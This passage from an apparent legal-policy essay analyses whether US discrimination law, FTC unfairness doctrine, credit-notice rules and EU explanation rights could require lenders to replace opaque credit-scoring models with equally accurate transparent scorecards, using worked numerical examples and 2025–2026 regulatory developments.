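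A limit on the number of loans can affect this comparison, though. The opaque model approves 1,080 of the 2,000 applicants and the scorecard approves 1,110. If the lender has money for only 1,080 loans, it must raise the scorecard's cut-off until 30 more people fail. If all 30 came from the second group, the approvals would be 600 and 480, the same as under the opaque model, and the scorecard would have no advantage in court. The applicant therefore has to compare the models with both approving only as many loans as the lender can make.

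### Opacity is not a disparity

None of these rules mentions legibility, and a legible one-page form may still heavily favour one group. If an opaque model approved 60 per cent of each group, the doctrine would give the applicant no claim, however little the lender could tell her about her refusal. To use the doctrine against opacity, she needs some link between the opacity and a disparity, and there are three possible links.

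#### The readable model may also be the fairer one

In the original example, the scorecard raises the ratio from 0.80 to 0.85. If it is accurate enough, the applicant can offer it at the third step, and the lender might have to adopt it. But she would win because of the 30 extra approvals, and the scorecard's legibility would be a side benefit. The result could easily change with different figures.

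| Model | First group approved | Second group approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 60% | 48% | 0.80 |
| Scorecard | 60% | 51% | 0.85 |
| Scorecard in a less favourable case | 60% | 46% | 0.77 |
| Second opaque model | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |

If all four models are equally accurate, the doctrine favours the second opaque model over both scorecards because it has the smallest disparity. In the less favourable case, the scorecard would reduce approvals in the second group from 480 to 460. Switching to it would increase the lender's disparate impact and could bring a new lawsuit. The 1978 employment guidelines treated a ratio below four-fifths as a rough sign of adverse impact, and the switch would lower the lender's ratio from exactly four-fifths to below it.

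Evidence from real data does not show that readable models are generally fairer or less fair. In the credit-card study by Blattner and colleagues, a simple formula narrowed the approval gap by about one percentage point, but a complex model under a regulator's supervision narrowed it much more. Jain and colleagues' hospital simulations are more encouraging for readable models. The scorecards were about as accurate as the neural networks, and their lowest ratio, 1.12, matched the networks' best. Two of the three ways of varying the networks gave slightly worse ratios, 1.18 and 1.19.

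A lender with a scorecard at 0.77 should therefore keep looking before it concludes that it must choose between a readable model and a fair one. In the hospital simulations, the researchers typically found more than 1,000 scorecards of nearly equal quality. With that many to choose from, the lender might find one at least as fair as the opaque model. If it cannot, discrimination law supports keeping the opaque model, and any argument for the scorecard has to rest on something other than discrimination law.

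#### Opacity may prevent the lender from proving necessity

At the second step, the lender has to justify its model. It can defend even a model that nobody understands by measuring the model's accuracy on new cases, which is evidence that the model serves its purpose. Employers have long defended tests in a similar way, by showing that people with higher scores do better work.

The defence is weaker if the applicant challenges the target that the model predicts. A lender could train its model to predict profit from late fees and then prove that the predictions are accurate. Black and colleagues want courts to make firms justify their chosen measure of performance. However, a lender can state its target openly even if its model is impossible to follow.

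Secrecy is a bigger problem for a defendant than complexity. Suppose an employer rents a hiring model from a vendor that won't reveal how it built or tested the model. If a court required proof of a reasonable search for alternatives, the employer might have none. It could solve this by getting the vendor's records, without switching to a simpler model.

Opacity can help a plaintiff. Title VII normally requires an employee to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. But if she shows that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, she may challenge the whole process as one practice. An employer might therefore have to defend all of an opaque model, but only the part of a transparent one that causes the disparity. That gives employers some reason to prefer transparent models, but it does not oblige them to use one.

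#### Opacity may prevent plaintiffs from finding an alternative

This is the most promising link, because the plaintiff carries the burden at the third step. With a scorecard, the applicant's expert can see where the disparity comes from. Suppose one line subtracts 10 points from anyone without an account older than two years, and the lender's records show that 20 people in the first group and 60 in the second missed the cut-off only because of it. Without that line, the scorecard would approve 620 people in the first group and 570 in the second, raising the ratio from 0.85 to 0.92. The expert would then check how much the change reduces accuracy.

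An expert can do something similar with an opaque model by removing an input and retraining it. But there may be hundreds of inputs to try, and the new model may reconstruct the missing one from the others. For example, a model without the age of the oldest account could get much the same information from the number of accounts and the applicant's age band, if the lender records one.

Opacity makes the search for alternatives harder but not impossible. The monitor found alternatives to Upstart's opaque model by trying different sets of inputs and training settings. An outsider most needs the lender's data on past applicants, which a published scorecard does not provide. A court could help a plaintiff more by ordering the lender to hand over its data or do the search itself than by requiring a scorecard.

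The difficulty of searching for alternatives from outside a lender is therefore a good argument for the duty to search that Black and colleagues propose. It supports a duty to use a transparent model only if a lender cannot meet its other obligations with an opaque one, and the Upstart case suggests that a lender often can.

### The federal retreat

Since April 2025 the US government has been abandoning the doctrine. President Trump's Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an end to disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order argues that such liability all but forces businesses to consider race and balance their results by group. It directs all agencies to give low priority to enforcing any statute or regulation that includes the doctrine, including the relevant part of Title VII. It also directs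 officials to review pending cases and existing settlements that rely on the doctrine.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Title VII still contains the language that Congress added in 1991, so an employee can bring a claim even if the government will not.

The change goes further in credit. Since 1977, the credit regulation had said that Congress intended an "effects test", its term for disparate impact, to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on April 22 that took effect on July 21, changed the regulation to say that the Act does not provide for an effects test.

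The CFPB's case rests on the wording of the statutes. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. Title VII forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker because of race, and the Fair Housing Act forbids acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute has no such phrase. It forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the CFPB reads this as banning only intentional discrimination.

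Opponents of the CFPB's reading have two good replies. A 1976 Senate report on the credit statute said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and it named *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court allowed disparate impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act, on real-estate lending, which doesn't mention effects either. The CFPB answers that a committee report cannot outweigh the text of the law, and that the lending section belongs to an act that mentions effects elsewhere, while the credit statute never does.

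The Supreme Court has not decided the question. Under its 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, courts must decide for themselves what a statute means, so they need not accept the CFPB's new reading or its old one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

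The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. Many opponents argued that the doctrine matters more as lenders use more artificial intelligence. The CFPB worried that fear of liability might lead lenders to take race into account when designing their policies, or deter them from trying cheaper methods.

The new regulation still forbids a lender to use a neutral criterion as a proxy for race if the lender designs or applies it intending to help or harm people of a particular race. Readable models may become more useful to plaintiffs under this rule. If a scorecard deducts points for living in certain postcodes, an applicant can see the line and ask why the lender included it. An opaque model could learn the same pattern without anyone at the lender noticing, and then there might be no intention to prove. A lender that wanted to discriminate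 could also use such a model to conceal its intention, and the rule does not require it to use a readable one.

In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims under federal antidiscrimination law, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, summarises the complaint, which alleges that the rule conflicts with the statute, that the CFPB failed to assess costs properly or answer comments, and that its acting director had no authority to serve. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. The second lawsuit, covered in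 Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, is the October challenge that Rouzer reports. It is before a federal court in Massachusetts.

### What survives

As of December 2026, the applicant's position depends mainly on what she applied for.

| Decision | Can she still bring a disparate impact claim? |
|---|---|
| A job | Yes, under Title VII, though federal agencies give such cases low priority |
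| A rented home, a mortgage or a home-equity loan | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
| A credit card, car loan or personal loan | Under federal law, only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading; otherwise only if her state allows it |

HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation. Without it, plaintiffs could still bring claims under the Fair Housing Act itself because of *Inclusive Communities*, as NCLC points out. But they would lose the regulation's rules on who must prove what, including its relatively generous standard for alternatives.

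Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), but not all of these laws cover disparate impact. The NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that a credit decision with a disparate impact may break state law. In May 2026, Maryland added to its fair housing law protections against policies with a discriminatory effect.

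The executive order also tells the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides these state laws or whether they violate the Constitution, and to take "appropriate measures". Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, a guide for lenders, advises them to keep doing disparate impact analysis because liability continues under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The CFPB also left in place the notices that lenders must send to people they refuse, which separately create duties to explain.

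An applicant anywhere in the country could still use the difference between 0.80 and 0.85 to argue for the scorecard if the lender makes mortgages. If it makes only personal loans, she could make that argument only under a state law that covers disparate impact or before a federal judge who disagrees with the CFPB.

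## Whether using the opaque model is an unfair practice

The applicant has no disparate impact claim if the lender approves every group at the same rate. She might still have a claim under the law on unfair business practices, because it covers injuries to consumers of any group.

### The three conditions

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair and deceptive practices in commerce. In 1994 Congress narrowed the meaning of "unfair" by adding section 5(n), whose text is on GovInfo, the federal government's site for official documents. The FTC may call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

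1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, "substantial injury to consumers".
2. The injury is "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves".
3. The injury is "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition".

The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for finding a practice unfair. A general policy in favour of transparent models would therefore not be enough, and the FTC would have to show that opaque models injure people.

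This law gives the FTC no power over banks or credit unions, so I assume the lender is a finance company. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which the CFPB enforces, applies the same three conditions to companies that provide consumer financial products. Neither law would stop a judge from using COMPAS, since a court is not a business.

### Whether opacity causes a substantial injury

Losing a loan can be a substantial injury. Upturn (2022), a non-profit that works on technology and equity, quotes a CFPB manual for bank examiners that gave lost money and denial of access to a product as examples. But the applicant's injury must come from the model's opacity. If the scorecard would also have refused her, she would have lost the loan either way. If the scorecard would have approved her, switching models would help her but hurt someone else. In the lender's second test, the opaque model was right and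 the scorecard wrong for 465 people, and the reverse was true for 435, so neither model makes many more mistakes than the other.

She has a better case if the opaque model kept her from finding a mistake. Suppose her credit record wrongly shows a missed payment. With the scorecard, she would see the points she lost for it, correct the record and borrow $10,000 at 12 per cent. With the opaque model, she never finds the mistake, so she borrows elsewhere at 18 per cent and pays up to $600 more in the first year. This is an ordinary financial loss, and the scorecard would probably have prevented it.

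An applicant who has lost no money and objects only that nobody can explain the decision will find it much harder to show an injury. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) reports that courts have generally looked for financial harm or a significant risk of some other concrete harm. (UDAP stands for "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".) The FTC's 1980 policy statement excludes trivial and speculative injuries, and says emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. But it does count a small harm to many people, so losses of a few dollars each among thousands of applicants might be enough.

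The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas want a broader definition of substantial injury. In *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they argue that a biased tool can cause such an injury by lowering the social standing of a whole group. That argument would not obviously cover a model that is equally unintelligible to everyone. Grant and colleagues' complaint that the lender failed to give an applicant proper consideration may be a good moral objection, but on its own it would probably not meet the first condition.

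### Whether applicants can avoid the injury

The applicant could avoid the opaque model by going to a lender with a published scorecard, but only if she knew that her lender's model was opaque and that the other lender existed. Few loan applicants know either. Upturn points out that consumers rarely know that an algorithm is evaluating them. The CFPB manual also noted that the law does not require people to take impractical steps, such as hiring an independent expert or suing over every harm. So the lender could hardly argue that she should have paid a statistician to work out how its model treats missed payments.

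The lender would have a better defence if it warned people in advance. Suppose its website says that nobody can explain the model's decisions, and three competitors offer similar loans using published scorecards. An applicant who chooses this lender anyway has arguably accepted the risk. But the warning would do little to help the lender's defence if all four lenders rented the same opaque model from one vendor, because applicants couldn't avoid the model by choosing a competitor.

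Gillis and colleagues report that scholars and regulators consider discrimination unavoidable by definition, because people cannot change characteristics such as race to get a better result. But whether people can avoid an opaque model depends on the market, so a regulator would have to find out what other lenders offer and what they tell applicants.

In August 2026, the FTC warned that secretly using personal data to set individual prices may violate the FTC Act, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026). The warning is about secrecy, so it would not cover a company that openly uses a model too complicated for anyone to follow.

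### What benefit remains when accuracy is equal

The third condition depends heavily on what the opaque model is compared with. In the lender's second test, the opaque model predicted 7,260 of 10,000 outcomes correctly.

| Alternative | Correct predictions by the alternative | Extra correct predictions by the opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| No model (random guessing) | 5,000 | 2,260 |
| Scorecard | 7,230 | 30 |

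Compared with having no model, the opaque model's better predictions let the lender approve more people who will repay and charge them less to cover defaults. Almost any injury from opacity would look small beside those benefits. But the opaque model makes only 30 more correct predictions than the scorecard, and it would make no more if the two models were equally accurate.

Section 5(n) does not mention alternatives, so the lender could argue for the first comparison. The FTC's past decisions favour the second. Upturn cites an article by Maureen Ohlhausen, then an FTC commissioner, who argued that only the harms and benefits of the specific practice under challenge should count. In a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the FTC weighed the effects of the manufacturer's failure to warn people properly, not the overall benefits of tractors. In a case against Apple, it considered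 the company's failure to tell customers about a 15-minute period in which further purchases could go through, not the benefits of the iPhone.

Under the same approach, the lender's practice would be using an opaque model when a scorecard was available, rather than using a model to make loans. Two commissioners, Lina Khan and Rebecca Slaughter, said more directly in a 2022 discrimination case that a benefit does not count if the company could obtain it without the harmful conduct. Gillis and colleagues also adopt a narrow comparison, because a regulator who counted every efficiency from using AI would have to accept many harmful models.

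The benefit must also go to consumers or competition. The scorecard's 30 extra errors don't help the lender's defence if they only reduce its profit, but they do if the lender would raise interest rates to cover them or if the errors are refusals of people who would have repaid. The lender could also claim that secrecy encourages innovation or prevents gaming. Upturn notes that the FTC also considers the cost of possible remedies, so the expense of switching models could count.

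Suppose the opaque model refuses 4,600 of 10,000 applicants. If 1 per cent of those refused lost their loans because of a mistake they would have found had the lender used the scorecard, and each paid $600 more elsewhere, the injury would be $27,600. By the earlier estimate, the scorecard's extra errors would cost the lender between $30,000 and $150,000. If the lender passed on the whole cost, the injury would not outweigh the benefit. If such mistakes caused 5 per cent of refusals, the injury would rise to $138,000, and the result would depend on which errors the scorecard makes. But if the models were exactly equal in accuracy and the lender could show no other benefit, even $27,600 would meet the third condition.

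### What unfairness covers that discrimination law does not

Selbst and Barocas wrote about discriminatory AI, not opacity, but several of the advantages they see in the FTC's authority would matter in a case about opacity too. Selbst and Barocas divide the gaps that the FTC could fill into four kinds:

- **Areas of life.** The FTC could act outside jobs, credit and housing, for example against a phone whose face recognition works badly for some groups.
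- **Companies.** Federal employment law covers employers, employment agencies and unions, but not the vendor of a hiring test. The FTC could act against the vendor.
- **Harms.** The FTC could address injuries that the discrimination statutes do not list.
- **Business practices.** It could stop a practice that makes discrimination more likely, even if the practice is not itself discriminatory.

Authority over vendors would be especially useful, because an order against one vendor might change the model that hundreds of lenders use.

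The FTC also has procedural advantages. According to The Regulatory Review's *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination*, the FTC has to prove only that an injury is likely, while a person who sues in federal court must allege a concrete injury of her own. The FTC can investigate companies, bring cases before its own tribunal, sue in federal court and issue rules.

Selbst and Barocas suggest that the FTC could regulate AI as it has regulated data security. Over two decades it has issued guidance and settled cases, and the settlements gradually showed companies which precautions it considers reasonable. Similarly, Upturn proposes that the FTC treat it as unfair for a company to deploy an algorithm without testing it for discrimination or searching for less discriminatory alternatives. A duty to search for transparent models could also develop through guidance and settlements, starting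 with cases against lenders that never tried a scorecard.

*Fighting Discrimination from Unfair Algorithms* (The Regulatory Review, 2023) points out that under the unfairness test the FTC does not have to prove a company's motives, so it can act even when the company doesn't know how its algorithm produces discriminatory results. This advantage weakens the case for transparent models, because a regulator who can measure a model's harmful effects has less need to see how the model works.

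### Withholding information as unfair in itself

In *Beyond Bias* (2020), the computer scientist Robert Sloan and the legal scholar Richard Warner come closer to treating opacity itself as the wrong. They are concerned with systems that let a misfortune in one part of a person's life damage the rest of it. In their example, Sally goes bankrupt after paying for treatment that saves her daughter's life. Her car insurer uses credit ratings to predict how safely people drive, so it raises her premium. Sloan and Warner want regulators to decide which effects of this kind are unfair.

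To do this, a regulator needs to know how a system scores people and how it turns scores into benefits or costs. Sloan and Warner would require the system's user to provide this information, and would presume that the system is unfair if the user does not. They argue for the presumption with the example of a poker game. Roger invites Sally to play and says that Alice, who is watching, may declare some of his cards wild. He knows what Alice will do but refuses to tell Sally. Even if Alice never intervenes, it is unfair to make Sally play without knowing whether the game is fair.

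The example is a good argument against secrecy, because Roger has information and withholds it. It is a weaker argument against complexity, because a lender with an unintelligible model may have nothing more to disclose. But the lender chose that model. If Roger could have picked an equally good game with known rules, Sally could reasonably have asked why he didn't.

Sloan and Warner propose only a presumption, so a company could rebut it by showing that its system's benefits have greatly outweighed the disadvantages and probably will continue to. They doubt that many companies could show this, partly because predictions tend to get worse as economic and social conditions change. It would be even harder to show for a lender that has an equally accurate scorecard.

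The proposal does not necessarily require a transparent model, though. The company would give the information to a regulator, who would tell the public why the system is fair or unfair. Sloan and Warner think that most consumers have neither the time nor the training to study the systems used to judge them. They also argue that regulators do not need a system's source code and that, for older kinds of model, good records of how developers chose the variables can provide much of what regulators need. A lender might therefore meet the requirement with a well-documented opaque model that its applicants couldn't understand.

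They would enforce the proposal through section 5(n) by treating the effects of an unfair system as a substantial injury when the harm is great enough. They acknowledge that this would greatly expand the FTC's power to judge fairness, so they refer to an "FTC-like" agency. They are therefore arguing for changing the law or reading it much more broadly, rather than describing what the FTC can do now.

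### Trading accuracy for a smaller disparity

Gillis and colleagues compared how disparate impact law and the unfairness test might treat the same models. They used three public data sets to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a borrower in Germany is a good credit risk, and whether a lender in the Boston area will approve a mortgage. They measured each model's accuracy and its gap in positive predictions between two groups, which were men and women in the German data and white and non-white people in the other two.

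For each data set they trained models of five common types, including decision trees, logistic regression and boosted trees. They varied the inputs and settings, and used several techniques for reducing disparities. After discarding the less accurate models, they had between 250 and 464 for each data set. They then chose one as the company's existing model and applied two rules to the alternatives:

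- **Disparate impact:** accept a less discriminatory alternative if it loses no more than a fixed amount of accuracy. They tried cut-offs of up to two percentage points.
- **Unfairness:** accept an alternative if it reduces the disparity enough to make up for the accuracy it loses. They tried rates from one point of disparity for each point of accuracy (1:1) to four points for each (4:1).

Each rule accepted some models that the other rejected. The table shows some of them, with the letters that Gillis and colleagues gave them.

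| Data | Model | Accuracy cut-offs | Trade-off rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | B | Passes only the loosest | Passes at 1:1 and 2:1 |
| Income | C | Passes the looser ones | Fails all |
| German credit | C | Fails all | Passes all |
| Boston mortgages | B | Passes | Fails all |
| Boston mortgages | C | Fails | Passes at two rates |

Model C for income reduced the disparity by only 0.75 points and lost no more than one point of accuracy. That small loss may make it good enough under disparate impact law, but the reduction in disparity is too small to pass at any of the trade-off rates. In the German data, some models nearly eliminated the disparity but were 4.5 points less accurate. No accuracy cut-off would allow that loss, though a trade-off rule could.

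The lender's scorecard was 0.3 points less accurate in the second test, but it would reduce the gap in approval rates from 12 points to 9. Even the strictest trade-off rate requires a reduction of only 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points, so the scorecard passes. It also passes a rule that allows an accuracy loss of one or two points, but fails a rule that allows no loss.

The uncertainty in the test could change one of these results. The true loss of accuracy might be as high as 0.9 points. At a rate of 4:1, the scorecard would then need a reduction of 3.6 points and would fail. At 2:1, it would need 1.8 points and would still pass.

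The lender might escape both rules if the existing disparity is too small to count. For the German data, Gillis and colleagues suppose that disparate impact law applies from a gap of 10 points and the unfairness test from 15, so the lender's gap of 12 points would count only under the first. They stress that regulators have not settled these thresholds, and that the unfairness test might be the less demanding of the two when a small disparity seriously harms a few people.

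All of these rules measure disparity, so under none of them does the scorecard benefit from being readable. If it left the gap at 12 points and lost 0.3 points of accuracy, it would fail at every trade-off rate. To count readability, a regulator would have to decide how much accuracy to give up so that applicants can find mistakes and plan their next application. Gillis and colleagues do not try to set such a rate, and they present their trade-offs between accuracy and disparity as only one possible reading of the law.

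### What agencies and courts have decided

As of December 2026, no US court or agency appears to have held that using an opaque model is in itself an unfair practice, even when an equally accurate transparent one was available. The closest decisions concern discrimination.

The FTC first used its unfairness power against discrimination in 2022, in a case against Passport Automotive Group, a chain of car dealers. When Passport arranged a loan for a customer, it normally added two percentage points to the interest rate, but its employees could reduce or remove this markup. From August 2017 to August 2020, Black customers paid on average about $291 more in markups than non-Latino white customers, and Latino customers about $235 more. A finance company had warned Passport about such differences at two of its dealerships.

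The FTC applied the three conditions. The customers had lost money. They could not have avoided the loss, because they didn't know that other people were paying less. And the FTC found no benefit in charging them more, partly because a less discriminatory policy could have met any business need Passport had. The FTC thus compared Passport's policy with an alternative, which supports comparing the lender's opaque model with its scorecard.

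Noah Phillips, one of two dissenting commissioners, argued that the FTC Act is not an antidiscrimination statute. He also worried that the FTC could condemn a legitimate practice, even if it had no less restrictive alternative, simply because the agency thought the benefits did not justify the disparity. Upturn replies that an algorithm will rarely lack a less discriminatory alternative. Phillips's second objection doesn't apply to the lender if an equally accurate scorecard is available.

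Passport agreed to a court order, so no judge ruled on the FTC's theory. In August 2026 the FTC abandoned that theory, saying that section 5 "contains no antidiscrimination cause of action", and agreed to modify some of Passport's obligations.

The CFPB had a similar setback. In March 2022 it changed its manual to tell examiners that unfair practices can include discrimination. The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and a federal court vacated the change in 2023. The court relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. The CFPB appealed but dropped the appeal in 2025.

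A claim about needless opacity would avoid the main objection in both cases, because it need not mention discrimination. An applicant who pays $600 more because she could not find a mistake has a fairly ordinary consumer complaint. But a rule against opaque models throughout the credit industry could face the same objection that Congress never clearly authorised it. The FTC would take less legal risk by bringing a single case about proven financial losses.

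Such a case could still affect other companies. If the FTC wins a contested case before its own tribunal and issues a final order, the FTC Act allows it to seek civil penalties from others that know of the order and continue the same practice. A settlement doesn't give the FTC this power.

### Rudin's comparison with false advertising

Under the stronger of Rudin's two proposals, selling an opaque model when an equally accurate transparent one exists could count as false advertising. The law already forbids deception, for which Gillis and colleagues give three conditions: a company misleads or is likely to mislead a consumer, the consumer interprets the company's message reasonably, and the message matters to the consumer's decision.

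A vendor would clearly risk breaking this law if it told lenders that its opaque model was more accurate than any scorecard when a scorecard was in fact just as accurate. The lenders in the earlier example, who pay their vendor $1 million a year, could be paying for an advantage that does not exist. A disclaimer in small print might not protect the vendor. In a case against the fuel-card company FleetCor, a federal court held that tiny, hard-to-understand disclaimers did not correct the overall impression the company's advertisements gave.

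Deception is harder to show if the vendor says nothing about scorecards. A buyer might assume a complicated, expensive model must be more accurate, but a court would need evidence that the vendor encouraged this belief. Rudin's weaker proposal would help, because a vendor that had to publish the accuracy of the best transparent model could not easily make false claims about its own model.

The false advertising argument is mainly useful to the people who buy models. The applicant never saw the vendor's brochure, so she could complain of deception only if the lender itself misled her, for example by advertising that its AI judges borrowers more accurately than any traditional scorecard.

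The Dodd-Frank Act also forbids "abusive" practices by financial companies, including taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's lack of understanding. An applicant does not understand an opaque model, but she would still have to show that the lender took unreasonable advantage of that. A lender that gains nothing from her confusion has a good defense.

### State laws

Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive practices, though the wording varies. These laws matter more now that federal agencies are doing less. Gillis and colleagues report that the New York attorney general has pursued cases that the CFPB abandoned. The Dodd-Frank Act also allows state attorneys general to enforce its ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices.

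The FTC Act does not let the applicant sue the lender herself, but state laws generally do. Many allow her to recover her lawyer's fees, and some provide minimum or multiple damages. These provisions could make a $600 loss worth taking to court. She would still need evidence that the opacity caused the loss, and the lender would have most of that evidence.

Federal officials may oppose some state rules on AI. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) criticises the proposal. The executive order behind it targets state laws that require companies to alter truthful outputs. A state could require lenders to use an equally accurate scorecard without making them give up accuracy. The requirement would be more open to challenge if it applied even when the scorecard was up to half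 a percentage point less accurate, since a lender could then point to up to 50 extra errors in every 10,000 decisions.

Many state laws also have large gaps. Gillis and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which seven states exempted most lenders and 21 exempted insurers. Nine limited private lawsuits against lenders and insurers, and two required consumers who lose to pay the company's legal fees. In the seven states that exempt most lenders, the applicant would probably have no claim under these laws even if she proved all three conditions.

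## Laws that require a decision to be understandable

An applicant who has no discrimination claim, and no financial loss to support an unfairness claim, may still have rights under laws about explanations. Some of these laws entitle people to reasons for a decision. Others require a system that people can understand or inspect, or require organizations to choose a safer or less intrusive alternative. Most allow an opaque model if its user can explain its decisions accurately.

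| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 | Can an opaque model with post-hoc explanations comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit notices | The main reasons for a refusal | In force | Yes, if the reasons are accurate |
| EU data protection law | An explanation of how an automated decision used a person's data | In force | Yes, if it describes what the model did |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role in a decision | Began in August 2026, with large gaps | Yes |
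| EU AI Act, Article 13 | A system whose output its users can interpret | Begins in December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably |
| French law on fully automated public decisions | A detailed explanation, and no secret or self-revising algorithm | In force | Probably not |
| Idaho law on pretrial risk tools | A tool open to public inspection | In force | Only if its owner discloses it |
| US product liability | A reasonably safe design | In force, with differences between states | Usually |
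| European proportionality review | The least intrusive of the equally effective methods | In force, mainly for public bodies | Not always |

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just say that her score was too low.

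The official commentary on the regulation describes a way to find these reasons in a points system. The lender compares the applicant's points on each line with the average for people whose totals were at or just above the cut-off. The applicant in the earlier example had 92 points and needed 100. Her comparison might look like this:

| Line of the scorecard | Her points | Average just above the cut-off | Difference |
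|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 6 | 15 | −9 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 37 | +3 |
| All other lines | 36 | 35 | +1 |
| Total | 92 | 101 | −9 |

The lender would give her use of credit as the first reason and the age of her oldest account as the second. An opaque model has no lines to compare, so the lender needs a post-hoc method such as SHAP to divide the score among the inputs. Two such methods can give different reasons for the same refusal, and a reason that merely sounds plausible does not satisfy the regulation.

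The notice can still be much less useful than the scorecard. According to the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It could tell her that she uses too much of her credit limit without telling her that using less than half would gain her 12 points.

The CFPB came close to restricting opaque models in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). As Cooley explained in *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a lender may violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act by using a model so complex that the lender can't identify the reasons for its decision. The CFPB added in a footnote that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of those approximations. Under a second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), a lender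 could not tick the closest reason on the CFPB's sample checklist if its model had refused the applicant for a different one.

The CFPB (2025) withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to a passage quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but for now the CFPB will not enforce or rely on them. The Act and the regulation still require specific reasons, and Cooley lists no 2026 changes to Regulation B that concern these notices.

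A court could therefore reach the 2022 circular's conclusion from the regulation itself. An applicant who receives false reasons can sue for her losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. But a lender that can show its explanations are accurate may keep its opaque model, even if an equally accurate scorecard is available.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people extra rights when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

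A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated in the same way, so that she could check the result.

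The Court of Justice took a different approach:

- The agency must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data.
- It can't meet this duty by sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the agency from explaining it.
- The Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.
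- If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much of it she may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The fourth point allows for counterfactual explanations, which a lender can give even if its model is opaque. The first point rules out an explanation that describes only how the model might have worked, so a lender that relies on SHAP or a similar method would have to show that the explanation matches what its model did.

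The judgment gives a lender some reason to prefer a short model. Publishing a formula with hundreds of terms would not satisfy the Court, but a one-page scorecard with the applicant's points filled in probably would.

The right is narrower if a person makes the final decision, but a company can't always avoid it by adding a human decision-maker. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR. On July 1, 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that disagreement had delayed a vote on the proposal.

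### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies to most uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and access to public benefits. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

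A lender could probably comply by telling an applicant that its model estimated her risk of default at 31 per cent, that the lender's limit is 25 per cent, and that her recent missed payments were the main reason. The article does not require a model that she or the lender can understand.

Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, set out in *Entry into force and application* (2024), Article 86 applied from August 2, 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but not Article 86. Obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

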